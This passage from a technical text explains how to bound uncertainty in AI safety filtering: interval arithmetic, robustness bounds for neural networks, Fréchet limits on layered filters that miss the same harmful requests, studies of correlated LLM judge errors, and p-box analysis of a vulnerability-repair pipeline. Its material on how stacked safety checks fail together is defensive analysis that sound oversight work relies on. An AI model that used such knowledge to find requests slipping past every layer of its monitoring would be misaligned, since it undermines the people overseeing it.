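Now 1/*p* − 1 is between 199 and 999, *f*/*s* is between 0.0102 and 0.0326, and the share is between 0.030 and 0.330. Each quantity appears only once, so it can't take two values at the same time. Interval arithmetic gives the exact range for any continuous formula in which each quantity appears once. If the team thinks review is worthwhile only when at least one flagged request in 35 (2.9%) is harmful, the second calculation shows that the filter meets this standard, while the first calculation can't show whether it does.

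The interval is exact if every combination of values within the limits is possible. If the filter's sensitivity tends to fall in months with many harmful requests, the true range may be narrower, but the interval will still contain it.

Hanada, Takada and colleagues (2018) note in *Interval-based Prediction Uncertainty Bound Computation in Learning with Missing Values* that interval arithmetic over many operations gives much wider results than necessary. They study models whose training data has gaps, such as a missing age that could be anything from 20 to 40, and bound the prediction over every way of filling the gaps. Their method analyses how the solution of the whole training problem depends on the missing values instead of tracking an interval through each operation. In most of their tests it gave narrower bounds than an existing interval-arithmetic method, and it was much faster. A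 later section covers systems that feed their own output back in, where this widening is even worse.

### Getting a narrower answer

Rewriting a formula so that each quantity appears once is the neatest remedy, but many formulas can't be rewritten that way. The alternatives below all use the original formula for the share of flagged requests that are harmful.

| Method | Share of flagged requests that are harmful |
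|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic on the usual formula | 0.026 to 0.451 |
| Same, with prevalence cut into 4 equal parts | 0.029 to 0.360 |
| Same, with prevalence cut into 40 parts and sensitivity into 6 | 0.030 to 0.333 |
| Ordinary arithmetic at two corners | 0.030 to 0.330 |

The last method works because the share always rises with prevalence and sensitivity and falls with the false-alarm rate. The operator therefore gets the upper end from the highest prevalence, highest sensitivity and lowest false-alarm rate, and the lower end from the opposite values. This takes two ordinary calculations, however often each quantity appears in the formula.

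Checking only the ends of an input interval can fail if the output rises and then falls between them. For example, the variance of a yes-or-no result with rate *x* is *x*(1 − *x*), which is 0 at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 but 0.25 at *x* = 0.5. Someone who checked only the ends would wrongly conclude that the variance is always 0.

Subdivision needs no such condition. The analyst cuts the input ranges into smaller boxes, applies interval arithmetic to each box and takes the lowest and highest results. A quantity with a narrow range can't take very different values in two places, so the answer gets closer to the true range as the boxes shrink, and it is a valid bound at every stage. The drawback is the number of boxes, which is 240 for the third row of the table and would be ten billion for ten quantities cut into ten parts each.

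An analyst can also search for the extremes directly. *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (Faza, Wauters and colleagues, 2026) describes this as solving two optimisation problems, one for the smallest output within the input limits and one for the largest. A search that stops at a local peak reports an upper end that is too low, which is more dangerous than the overestimate interval arithmetic would give. The analyst can solve this by using the search to find values the output really reaches and interval arithmetic on boxes to find limits it can't exceed, then splitting the boxes until the two figures are close.

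Searching is slow when each evaluation is a long simulation, so engineers often replace the simulation with a faster learned approximation. Faza and colleagues go further and train neural networks to predict the output interval directly from the input interval. This was much faster than searching, and they report accurate intervals. But the network can get the ends of an interval wrong, so anyone who relies on it for a bound also needs a limit on the network's error.

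### Sampling when nobody can see inside the code

Sometimes the analyst can only run a program and look at its output. Drawing random inputs from within their limits and recording the most extreme outputs badly underestimates the range when there are many inputs. Suppose an output is the sum of 100 errors, each between −1 and 1. The sum could be anything from −100 to 100, and it reaches those extremes only when every error is at the same limit. If the analyst draws each error independently from a uniform distribution, the sum has a standard deviation of about 5.8, and a million runs would almost certainly all stay between −35 and 35, because high and low draws mostly cancel out.

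Kreinovich and Ferson published a way round this in 2004. Pownuk, Kosheleva and Kreinovich (2016), in *Limitations of Realistic Monte-Carlo Techniques*, explain it for a program whose output changes roughly in proportion to small changes in its inputs. If input *i* can be off by at most Δ*ᵢ*, and the output changes by *cᵢ* for each unit of change in that input, the output can be off by at most

Δ = |*c*₁|Δ₁ + |*c*₂|Δ₂ + … + |*cₙ*|Δ*ₙ*

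The analyst could measure every *cᵢ* by changing one input at a time, but this takes *n* + 1 runs. The alternative is to draw all the input errors at once from Cauchy distributions, which have very heavy tails. Each distribution has a width parameter, and the analyst sets it to Δ*ᵢ*. When independent normal errors add up, their widths combine as the square root of the sum of squares, so 100 errors of width 1 give a total of width 10. Cauchy widths simply add, giving 100. The change in the output therefore follows a Cauchy distribution whose width is exactly the Δ that the analyst wants. After *N* runs with output changes *y*₁ to *y_N*, the estimate of Δ is the value that solves

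1/(1 + (*y*₁/Δ)²) + … + 1/(1 + (*y_N*/Δ)²) = *N*/2

The number of runs needed depends on the accuracy required, not on the number of inputs. This saves work for a program with thousands of inputs, though it wastes work if there are only three. With *N* runs, the standard error is about √(2/*N*) of the estimate, or 10% for 200 runs. For a cautious figure, an operator can add about 20% to an estimate from 200 runs, since the estimate is as likely to be low as high.

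Cauchy draws often fall outside the limits on the inputs. Pownuk and colleagues prove that any scheme that keeps its draws within the limits needs a number of runs that grows exponentially with the number of inputs, even if the draws depend on one another. For example, a coin toss could set each error to its upper or lower limit, but with 100 inputs each run would have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of reaching the worst case. If a program rejects impossible inputs, the analyst can divide all the errors in a run by the same number, then multiply the resulting change in output by that number.

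All this depends on the output being roughly linear over the whole range of inputs. The share of flagged requests that are harmful is not, because prevalence can vary by a factor of five. A linear approximation at the midpoint of the input limits gives a range of −0.006 to 0.256 for that share. The lower end is impossible, since a share cannot be negative, and the upper end is well below the true upper limit of 0.330.

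### Intervals through a neural network

A neural network is a long formula, so analysts can carry intervals through it too. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and then applies a simple function to each result. The most common of these functions is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It is convenient to describe each interval by its centre and its radius, or half-width. For a layer with weights *W* and constants *b*,

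new centre = *W* × centre + *b*

new radius = |*W*| × radius

where |*W*| contains the weights with their minus signs removed. The radii use |*W*| because an input can push the result as far up as down, whatever the sign of its weight. Suppose two inputs have centres 0.5 and 0.2 and both have radius 0.1, the weights are 2 and −3, and the constant is 0. The new centre is 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.4 and the new radius is 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the result lies between −0.1 and 0.9. The ReLU never decreases, so it can be applied to the two ends, giving 0 to 0.9. Repeating this layer by layer is known as interval bound propagation, and it costs about as much as running the network twice.

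Propagating intervals through a neural network gives loose bounds because it ignores the dependence between units. Suppose one unit computes *x*, another computes −*x*, and the next layer adds them. The sum is always 0, but if *x* is between −1 and 1, each unit's interval is −1 to 1, so the interval for the sum is −2 to 2. A real network has thousands of units that share inputs, so the intervals can grow quickly with depth.

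Linear relaxation keeps that record by bounding each unit with two linear functions of the original input, one never above the unit's value and one never below it, rather than with two numbers. For *x* and −*x*, these bounds are exact and add up to 0. ReLU isn't linear, so its bounds are approximate when its input *z* can be negative or positive. If *z* is between *l* < 0 and *u* > 0, the line *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*) is never below ReLU(*z*), and the line 0 is never above it. For example, ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) equals the absolute value of *x*. When *x* is between −1 and 1, the upper lines are (*x* + 1)/2 and (−*x* + 1)/2, which add up to 1. Linear relaxation therefore bounds the output between 0 and 1, its true range, while interval bound propagation gives 0 to 2.

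CROWN, one of the methods that Faza and colleagues test, works this way. The straight-line bounds are usually still somewhat loose in a deep network, and they take more computation. Analysts can tighten them by splitting the inputs into boxes, as with an ordinary formula.

If these methods show that a filter's score stays above its threshold for every input in a box, no change within the box can get a request past the filter. Hanada and colleagues use their bounds similarly, reporting a class only if the whole interval is on one side of the decision line and otherwise answering "unknown".

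But these bounds only limit how much an output varies when its input or training data varies, so an output can satisfy them and still be far from the truth. For example, a filter that scores every request 0 has an output interval of zero width and catches nothing. Bounding the distance from the truth requires a comparison with trusted labels, as in the previous section. Once the operator has that bound, interval arithmetic can carry it through later steps. If a reward model scores an answer 0.7 and the error on that answer is at most 0.1, the next step should use the interval from 0.6 to 0.8.

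### Checks that may miss the same requests

Operators often put a second filter behind the first, so that a harmful request gets through only if both miss it. Suppose the first misses 5% of harmful requests and the second misses 10%, each measured on all harmful requests. The share that gets through both is the product of these rates, 0.5%, only if the filters' misses are independent, which can't be determined from the two miss rates alone.

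The miss rates still limit the answer. Every request that both filters miss is among the 5% that the first misses, so the share can't exceed 5%. It would be exactly 5% if the second filter missed everything that the first missed. At the other extreme, the two sets of missed requests might not overlap at all, and then nothing gets through. An overlap is unavoidable only if the miss rates add up to more than 100%. For miss rates *a* and *b*, the general result is

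max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ share missed by both ≤ min(*a*, *b*)

These are the Fréchet limits. They are sharp, since both ends can occur. In a month with 5,000 harmful requests, they allow between 0 and 250 misses.

| What the operator knows about the overlap | Share missed by both | Misses in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% to 5% | 0 to 250 |
| Missing a request makes the other filter no less likely to miss it | 0.5% to 5% | 25 to 250 |
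| The correlation between misses is 0.3 | 2.5% | 123 |
| Misses are independent | 0.5% | 25 |

The third row comes from the definition of correlation for two yes-or-no events:

share missed by both = *ab* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

With *r* = 0.3, the chance that both filters miss is 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.0654, or about 2.5%, five times the figure for independence. A correlation of 0.3 is larger than it sounds, because the maximum for these two filters is 0.69, reached when the second misses everything the first does.

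If the operator has only limits on each filter's miss rate, the upper end of the joint miss rate is the smaller of the upper limits. If the first filter misses at most 8% of cases and the second misses at most 15%, at most 8% get past both. Without evidence about how much the misses overlap, the operator can guarantee only the better filter's limit.

The same reasoning works for *n* layers. The share that all of them miss is at most the smallest miss rate. Each layer *i* catches a share 1 − *aᵢ*, so together they catch at most the sum of these shares and miss at least *a*₁ + … + *aₙ* − (*n* − 1), or zero if that is negative. The gap between the independence figure and the worst case grows quickly as layers are added. Four layers that each miss 10% would let through 0.01% under independence, or one request every two months at 5,000 harmful requests a month. In the worst case they would let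 through 10%, or 500 a month.

We can estimate the false alarms from adding a second filter fairly precisely, even before we know how many more harmful requests it will catch. If the system blocks a request when either filter flags it, and the filters wrongly flag 1% and 3% of harmless requests, it blocks at least 3% of them and at most 1% + 3% = 4%. With about a million harmless requests, that is 30,000 to 40,000 wrongly blocked.

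A majority vote can do worse than one filter. Suppose three filters each miss 10% of harmful requests, and the system blocks a request when at least two flag it. Each harmful request that gets through accounts for at least two misses. The misses add up to 30% of the number of harmful requests, so at most 15% of harmful requests can get through. The rate reaches 15% if every request missed by any filter is missed by exactly two. If the filters' errors were independent, 2.8% would get through.

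### How often failures have coincided

Software engineers had this problem long before language models. They hoped to make programs reliable by having separate teams write several versions and letting the versions vote. John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported a test of this idea in 1986. They had 27 programmers at two universities write versions of the same missile-launch decision program without communicating, then ran the versions on a million random inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports that several versions failed on the same input significantly more often than independence predicts, and that later work traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in geometric calculations.

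Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They used the original specification with 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the original entrance test of 200 cases. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

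Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 131. About two-thirds of the 17,296 groups of three had no failures. But the 115 expected shared failures correspond to only about 0.3 failures per group of three, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failures by a factor of several hundred. For a filter's operator, a second check is probably worth having, but multiplying failure rates is a very poor way to estimate how much it helps.

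Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, reach a similar result on a wider range of tasks, covering 224 programming problems, 12 models and 5 languages. If two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests independently, they are expected to share *F*₁*F*₂/*T* failures, but the programs in the study shared far more. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain expected under independence. When all the programs came from the same model, the gain was less than 30% of that expected under independence.

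Shared errors are also common when language models judge text, a task closer to safety filtering. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of 1,000 items, so the Fréchet limits on the number of items all nine get wrong are 0 and 282. If the errors were independent, the expected number would be 0.04, but the actual number was 51. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%.

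Some of this overlap may come from the items rather than the models, since people disagreed about many of the items and the "correct" answer was the most popular one. To allow for this, Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed, but this explained only 7% of the shortfall against independent voting, or 13.5% with finer groups. Other sources of shared difficulty could remain. The distinction matters little to an operator, because a request that two filters miss gets through whether they share a flaw or the request is hard to recognise.

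Using models from different companies doesn't reliably keep checks from failing together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. If the two filters above had a correlation of 0.56, they would jointly miss 4.2% of harmful requests, close to the worst case of 5%. Errors were about as correlated among frontier judges from different companies as among three Gemini models. The lowest correlation, 0.07, was between frontier models and small open-weight models. Adding the small models to a panel of six frontier models raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three strongest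 models alone reached 93.3%.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that more accurate models make more similar errors, even when they come from different companies and have different architectures. On one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. This figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often they fail together.

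Different systems depend on different kinds of overlap between errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. These shared errors hurt the majority vote, which scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model. But all 15 models were wrong together on only 1.6% of the questions. A system that blocks a request when any filter flags it misses a harmful request only if every filter misses it, although 15 filters could raise too many false alarms.

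Operators may be able to choose filters that fail on different requests. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the writing of 38 models in pairs, measuring difference by how well a compression program could shorten two models' texts together. Pairs with more different writing tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. The excess of shared wrong answers over chance was about half as large in the most different fifth of pairs as in the most similar fifth. Because some excess remained, an operator could use this measure to shortlist filters but not to claim that they fail independently.

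High confidence doesn't reveal shared errors either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a small exploratory comparison on 46 science questions, GPT-4.1 and several Claude models sometimes agreed on the same wrong answer, and each usually kept giving that answer when asked repeatedly. None of these studies measured safety filters on harmful requests, so we can't take a correlation from them for the running example. Still, they make independence a poor default and the second row of the table above (0.5% to 5%) a reasonable assumption for filters trained on similar data.

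### Measuring the overlap

The operator can narrow the Fréchet limits by running both filters on the same labelled harmful requests and counting those that both miss. The pair can then be treated as one filter that misses a request only when both do, so the exact limits from the previous section apply without any assumption about dependence. If both filters miss the same 3 requests out of 300, the 95% upper limit on the joint miss rate is 2.6%. If they have no joint misses, the limit is 1.0%, or 50 misses in 5,000 harmful requests instead of 250.

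Separate tests can't do this, however large they are. If an operator tests each filter on a different set of a million examples, they will know both miss rates almost perfectly, but the joint miss rate could still be anywhere from 0% to 5%.

Proving a very low joint miss rate takes many examples. The operator needs about 600 harmful requests with no joint misses to support the 0.5% that independence predicts, and about 30,000 to support 0.01% for a system of four layers. Hossain and colleagues recommend estimating shared errors from a small trusted sample, and use about 100 labelled examples to choose between voting methods. That may be enough to choose a method, but 100 examples with no joint misses can't support an upper limit below about 3%.

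If the second check is expensive, such as a human reviewer, it only has to examine the requests that the first one missed. Suppose the first filter misses at most 5% of harmful requests, and the reviewer misses 6 out of a random sample of 60 of those. The 95% upper limit on the reviewer's miss rate is then about 19%, so the joint miss rate is at most 5% × 19%, or just under 1%. This calculation can't use the reviewer's miss rate on harmful requests in general, because the requests that reach the reviewer are the ones that were hard for the filter. If the 5% is itself a confidence limit, the chance that at least one of the two limits is wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances of being wrong.

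Testing some of the layers together also helps when nobody can run all of them together. The share that three filters all miss can't exceed the share that any two of them both miss. If the operator has shown that the first two jointly miss at most 2%, then all three jointly miss at most 2%, whatever the third one does. Stages of a longer pipeline, such as one that writes and checks code repairs, can also fail together and need the same joint tests.

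Reporting the joint count of failures is safer than reporting an average correlation. Hossain and colleagues altered the reference labels in one dataset so that a group of judges with the same weakness was wrong together more often. The average correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which looked like greater independence, but the majority's decisions became less reliable.

A joint limit needs the same allowances for changed traffic and for attackers as a limit on one filter.

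## Probability boxes: using a range together with a mean

Interval arithmetic uses only the two ends of each range, so it ignores any average the analyst may know. A *probability box*, or p-box, also uses the average, such as the 3% in the earlier example of a filter whose monthly miss rate always lies between 2% and 8%. It consists of two curves that enclose the unknown cumulative distribution.

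At each value *x*, the upper curve gives the largest possible share of cases at or below *x*, and the lower curve gives the smallest. If the analyst knows only a minimum and a maximum, the upper curve jumps from 0 to 1 at the minimum and the lower curve makes the same jump at the maximum, so the box contains the same information as an interval. If the two curves coincide, the box is an ordinary distribution.

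### Deriving the curves

Write *a* for the minimum, *b* for the maximum and *μ* for the mean. Suppose a share *p* of cases is at or below some value *x* that is less than the mean. The mean is as high as it can be when all of those cases are exactly at *x* and all the others are at *b*. Therefore

*μ* ≤ *px* + (1 − *p*)*b*, which gives *p* ≤ (*b* − *μ*)/(*b* − *x*)

This is the upper curve between *a* and *μ*. From the mean upwards it is 1, since every case could be at the mean. For an *x* above the mean, the mean is as low as it can be when the cases at or below *x* are all at *a* and the rest are only just above *x*. This gives the lower curve:

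*p* ≥ (*x* − *μ*)/(*x* − *a*)

Below the mean the lower curve is 0.

For the filter, the share of months with a miss rate of *x* or more is at most (*μ* − *a*)/(*x* − *a*). At 5% this is (3 − 2)/(5 − 2), or one month in three. No lower limit would hold, because a filter that misses 5% in one month out of three and 2% in the others averages exactly 3%. *PROBABILITY BOUND ANALYSIS* (Iskandar, 2021) gives formulas for several other combinations of facts, and the table applies them to the same question.

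| What the operator knows, besides the range of 2% to 8% | Largest share of months with a miss rate of 5% or more |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| The median is 3% | 50% |
| The mean is 3% | 33% |
| The mean is 3% and the standard deviation is 1 percentage point | 20% |

Each limit is sharp at a single value of *x*, but no distribution with the right mean can reach the edge of the box at every value at once. A distribution that followed the lower curve everywhere would have an average miss rate of 4.8% rather than 3%. The box therefore contains some distributions that the operator has already ruled out, so the mean is worth recording alongside it.

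A p-box avoids the need to choose a shape for the distribution, but the result still depends heavily on the ends of the range. Iskandar reanalysed a published study of computer-assisted knee replacement that had little data for several inputs. With ordinary distributions, the operation was worth its cost in every simulation. With p-boxes over the same ranges, a small part of the box for net benefit fell below zero. With ranges ten times as wide, the box extended to a loss of at least £600,000.

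### Cutting, combining and reassembling

An analyst calculates with p-boxes by cutting each one into slices of probability and treating each slice as a weighted interval. Suppose the number of harmful requests varies between 1,000 and 5,000 a month and averages 2,000. The operator ranks the months once by miss rate and once by number of harmful requests, then cuts each ranking into quarters.

| Quarter of months | Miss rate | Harmful requests |
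|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2% to 3.3% | 1,000 to 2,333 |
| Second | 2% to 4% | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| Third | 2% to 6% | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Highest | 2% to 8% | 1,000 to 5,000 |

The low end of each interval comes from the upper curve at the start of the slice, and the high end comes from the lower curve at the end. For example, the lower curve for the miss rate reaches 25% at 3.3%, so at least a quarter of months have a miss rate of 3.3% or less.

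The operator then multiplies every miss-rate interval by every interval for harmful requests, which gives 16 intervals for the number of misses. If the two quantities are independent, each interval has probability 1/16. All 16 start at 20 misses. Four extend past the requirement of 250, with two ending at 300 and two at 400. The chance of more than 250 misses in a month is therefore at most 4/16, or 25%.

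Reassembling the intervals gives a p-box for the number of misses. At each value, the lower curve is the total probability of the intervals that end at or below it, and the upper curve is the total probability of those that start at or below it. (Iskandar describes this correctly in the text but swaps the two curves in the formula beside it.) For a more complicated model, the analyst replaces the multiplication with a search for the lowest and highest output within each combination of intervals.

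Replacing the quarters with thinner and thinner slices lowers the limit from 25% to about 13%. This is still not the tightest possible limit, because the slices come from boxes that include distributions with the wrong mean. Calculated directly from the ranges and means, the largest chance that two independent quantities can produce is 8.3%.

Independence may well be false, since an organised attack could raise both the number of harmful requests and the miss rate in the same month. Without independence, the operator doesn't know the weights of the 16 combinations, only that the weights of the four combinations containing any given quarter must add up to 25%. The four combinations that extend past 250 could then have a total weight of up to 50%.

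| What the operator assumes about dependence | Chance of more than 250 misses, with quarters | Same, with very thin slices | Average misses a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | at most 25% | at most 13% | 60 |
| Anything possible | at most 50% | at most 33% | 50 to 90 |

The last column comes directly from the ranges and means. Even with no assumption about dependence, the average is much easier to bound than any single month, which could still have 20 to 400 misses. An operator who must average at most 100 misses a month can show that the filter meets this requirement, but the averages don't help if the limit applies to every month.

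Allowing for any dependence between the inputs is simple when the calculation is a single multiplication. For a model that the analyst can run but not inspect, Iskandar assumes independence and describes dependence between p-boxes as an open problem.

### The link to Dempster–Shafer structures

A set of intervals with probabilities attached is also called a Dempster–Shafer structure. Each probability applies to its interval as a whole, and the structure doesn't specify how that probability is spread within the interval. The *belief* in a claim is the total probability of the intervals in which the claim is true everywhere. Its *plausibility* is the total probability of the intervals in which it is true somewhere. With quarters and assuming independence, the claim "at most 250 misses" has a belief of 75% and a plausibility of 100%, which are the heights of the p-box's two curves at 250.

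A structure can contain more information than its p-box. Suppose one structure gives half its probability to [1, 3] and half to [2, 4], while another gives half to [1, 4] and half to [2, 3]. The two structures have the same lower and upper ends, so they produce the same p-box. But the belief that the value lies between 2 and 3 is 0 in the first structure and 50% in the second. An analyst who needs the probability of a middle range should therefore keep the intervals, not just the curves.

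### A pipeline that finds and repairs vulnerable code

Mezzi, Papotti and colleagues (2024), in *Risks of uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines*, apply p-boxes to a chain of learned components. A classifier flags code that looks vulnerable, a repair tool tries to fix whatever the classifier flagged, and the classifier then checks the result. Write *r* for the classifier's sensitivity, which software researchers usually call recall, and *f* for the share of flagged vulnerabilities that the tool repairs. The tool can't repair what the classifier misses, so

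share of vulnerabilities repaired = *f* × *r*

If a share *P* of the code is vulnerable at the start, a share *P*(1 − *fr*) is vulnerable at the end. Mezzi and colleagues assume that the tool never breaks sound code and that the classifier works as well on repaired code as on the original.

The final check affects only how many vulnerabilities developers believe were repaired. Suppose there are 100 vulnerabilities, the recall is 74% and the tool repairs half of what it receives. The classifier flags 74, and the tool repairs 37 of them. If recall is again 74% on the 37 failures, the final check catches 27 and passes 10, so the developers count 47 repairs instead of 37. The real number of failures that pass could be quite different, because the classifier's errors on the two passes are unlikely to be independent. If it flagged a piece of code once and the repair barely changed that code, it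 will probably flag it again.

To find out how much recall varies, Mezzi and colleagues collected published results for AI vulnerability detectors. After removing 30 outliers they had 2,328 recall values from 115 publications, with a minimum of 0.07, a maximum of 1.00 and a mean of 0.74. From the formula for the upper curve, the share of detectors at the minimum is at most

(1 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.07) = 28%

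and the share with a recall of 0.5 or less is at most (1 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.5) = 52%. With a repair tool that fixes half of what it receives, these figures answer different questions:

| Question | Share of vulnerabilities repaired |
|---|---|
| What might a single detector of unknown recall achieve? | 3.5% to 50% |
| What is the average over all the detectors? | 37% |
| How many detectors would achieve 25% or less? | Between 0% and 52% of them |

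The average share of vulnerabilities repaired is exactly 0.5 × 0.74, or 37%, whatever the distribution of recall, provided that the tool works equally well on the code each detector flags. This average would suit an insurer that covers many companies with different detectors. A company that buys one detector depends on that detector's recall, so it needs the range of 3.5% to 50% until it has tested the product. A test narrows the range far more than any analysis of the market. If the detector finds 222 of 300 known vulnerabilities in the company's own code, the Clopper–Pearson limits on its recall are about 69% and 79%, and the pipeline repairs between 34% and 39%.

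The p-box is also an odd choice for these data. Mezzi and colleagues had all 2,328 values and could have counted how many were at or below 0.5, but they reduced them to a minimum, a maximum and a mean. Kolmogorov–Smirnov limits, which put a band of constant height around the observed cumulative curve, would keep much more of the information. With 2,328 independent values, the 95% band extends 2.8 percentage points above and below the curve. Values from the same publication are probably related, but even if the data carried only as much information as 115 independent values, the band would extend about 13 points each way, which is still much narrower than the p-box's range of 0% to 52%. Neither method corrects for the difference between published recall and recall on a buyer's code. Also, because outliers were removed, 0.07 may not be the true minimum.

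### Checking the reported intervals

Some of the study's results don't agree with its formula. For the 50% repair tool, Mezzi and colleagues report that the pipeline repairs between 0.03 and 0.50 of vulnerabilities, which matches the formula apart from rounding. If half the code is vulnerable at the start, the vulnerable share at the end should be between 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 and 0.5 × (1 − 0.035) = 0.48, but they report 0.25 to 0.34. An upper end of 0.34 would require a minimum recall of about 0.64, but the data include detectors with a recall of 0.07.

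The p-box uses the mean as well as the range. The mean fixes the average final share at 0.5 × (1 − 0.37) = 0.315, but it doesn't improve the worst case, because the final share for a single detector can still be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.48.

The simulation code in the paper's appendix doesn't explain the gap either. It draws random probability levels, reads a recall value from each edge of the p-box at each level, and runs the pipeline once for each value. It doesn't show how the results become one interval. Taking the lowest and highest results would give 0.25 to 0.48, and averaging the results along each edge would give about 0.26 to 0.40. Since neither procedure produces 0.34, a reader who needs a bound for one detector should use 0.48.

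A similar problem affects the number of undetected vulnerabilities, which includes failed repairs that the final check passes. Mezzi and colleagues report that this number is 1.37 to 1.38 times the number missed by the first check, and conclude that it is less uncertain than the other results. Their formula for the ratio is 1 + (1 − *f*)*r*, which equals 1.37 at the mean recall but varies from 1.04 to 1.5 over the full range of recall, so the narrow interval describes an average detector. These figures come from the 2024 version of the study. A journal version, *Risks of ignoring uncertainty propagation in AI‐augmented security pipelines*, appeared in 2025.

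Mezzi and colleagues also examine AIBugHunter, a real system that joins the detector LineVul to the repair tool VulRepair. Its developers evaluated the two parts separately and reported a recall of 0.86 for LineVul and a repair accuracy of 0.44 for VulRepair. At those rates, LineVul would flag 756 of 879 vulnerable code samples, and VulRepair would repair 333 of those 756. Mezzi and colleagues compare a point estimate of 0.44 with a simulated range of 0.03 to 0.47.

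The point estimate should be lower, because repairing 333 of 879 samples is a rate of 0.38, while 0.44 is the rate for samples the detector has already flagged. The upper end of 0.47 is higher than the formula allows, since even a perfect detector can't raise the long-run rate above 0.44. This may be chance, because the simulation decides each repair at random and the standard deviation for 879 samples is 1.7 percentage points.

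The lower end of 0.03 assumes that LineVul could be as poor as the worst detector in the collection. That is reasonable for a buyer whose code is so unusual that the published recall doesn't apply to it, but very pessimistic for anyone else. If both published rates hold for the buyer's code, the remaining uncertainty is whether the vulnerabilities LineVul finds are easier or harder to repair than the rest. The share repaired is then between 0.86 + 0.44 − 1 = 30% and 44% by the Fréchet limits, and 38% if detection and repair are independent.

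### Limits on the distance between a simulation and reality

Engineers often have a simulation of a whole system and separate measurements of its real parts, but no end-to-end tests of the real system. In *Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation*, Reeb, Patel and colleagues (2022) show how to get an upper limit on the real system's failure rate in this situation. They were thinking of products such as driver-assistance systems, whose sensors and controllers come from different suppliers.

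Their limits apply to the distance between two distributions, one simulated and one real. They mainly use the *maximum mean discrepancy*, which is the largest difference between the two distributions in the average of any function from a chosen family of smooth functions. The calculation follows the signal through the system:

1. The engineers run the simulation and record every signal that passes between components. They also set a limit on the distance between the simulated inputs and the inputs that the system will face in use.
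2. For the first component, they take the measured pairs of real inputs and outputs and give each pair a weight. They consider every set of weights that keeps the inputs within the distance limit.
3. Among those sets, they find the one that puts the real outputs furthest from the simulated outputs. That distance becomes the limit on the input to the next component.
4. After the last component, they look for the output distribution that has the most failures while staying within the final limit. Its failure rate is the upper limit for the real system.

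Suppose the limit allows real traffic to contain twice as many long messages as the simulated traffic, and the real component handles long messages worst. The search will then put as much weight on long messages as the limit allows. This accounts for possible differences between the simulated and real components' behavior, and between the simulated and real inputs.

If the engineers measured distance by total variation, the last step would only add the final limit to the simulated failure rate, like the earlier allowance for changed traffic. Reeb and colleagues avoid total variation because samples can't give a reliable estimate of it. They also tighten the last step by assuming that outputs become less likely the further they are past the failure threshold. An engineer would have to justify this assumption for a real system.

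They tested the method on eight benchmark problems, five of them with several components, and set each failure threshold so that the true failure rate was 1%. They compared it with two simpler methods. One calculates a Clopper–Pearson limit from the number of failures in the simulation. The other trains a second model of each component on the real measurements and uses the disagreement between the two models as a safety margin. The table gives the share of 40 runs in which each method's upper limit was wrong because it fell below the true rate of 1%.

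| Simulated components and inputs | Distance method | Clopper–Pearson on simulated failures | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accurate | 5% | 0% | 17.5% |
| Inaccurate components | 0% | 22.5% | 27.5% |
| Biased inputs | 0% | 67.5% | 70% |
| Both inaccurate | 0% | 67.5% | 75% |

The Clopper–Pearson limit fails here because it bounds the simulation's failure rate. More simulated runs would tighten the limit without making it more accurate about the real system.

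The distance method's limits were almost always right but often too high to be useful, averaging between 1.1% and 93% depending on the problem and set-up. Even with accurate components and inputs, the average limits for the five problems with several components were between 9% and 36%. All eight systems truly fail 1% of the time, but if the requirement were a failure rate of at most 5%, only one would typically pass, and only with unbiased inputs. Reeb and colleagues acknowledge that the limits are larger than safety applications usually require, and suggest using them as a check before expensive real-world tests.

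Reeb and colleagues' proof that the limit holds requires the measured inputs to cover everything each component will receive in use. The two wrong limits in their experiments occurred on a problem where the limit was already close to 1%, and they attribute them to measurements that were not dense enough. The benchmark systems took between 1 and 16 numbers as input, and the method can handle roughly 1,000 measurements per component. A safety filter takes text, which can vary in far more ways, so 1,000 measured requests can't come close to covering what people might send.

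## Fuzzy numbers and degrees of possibility

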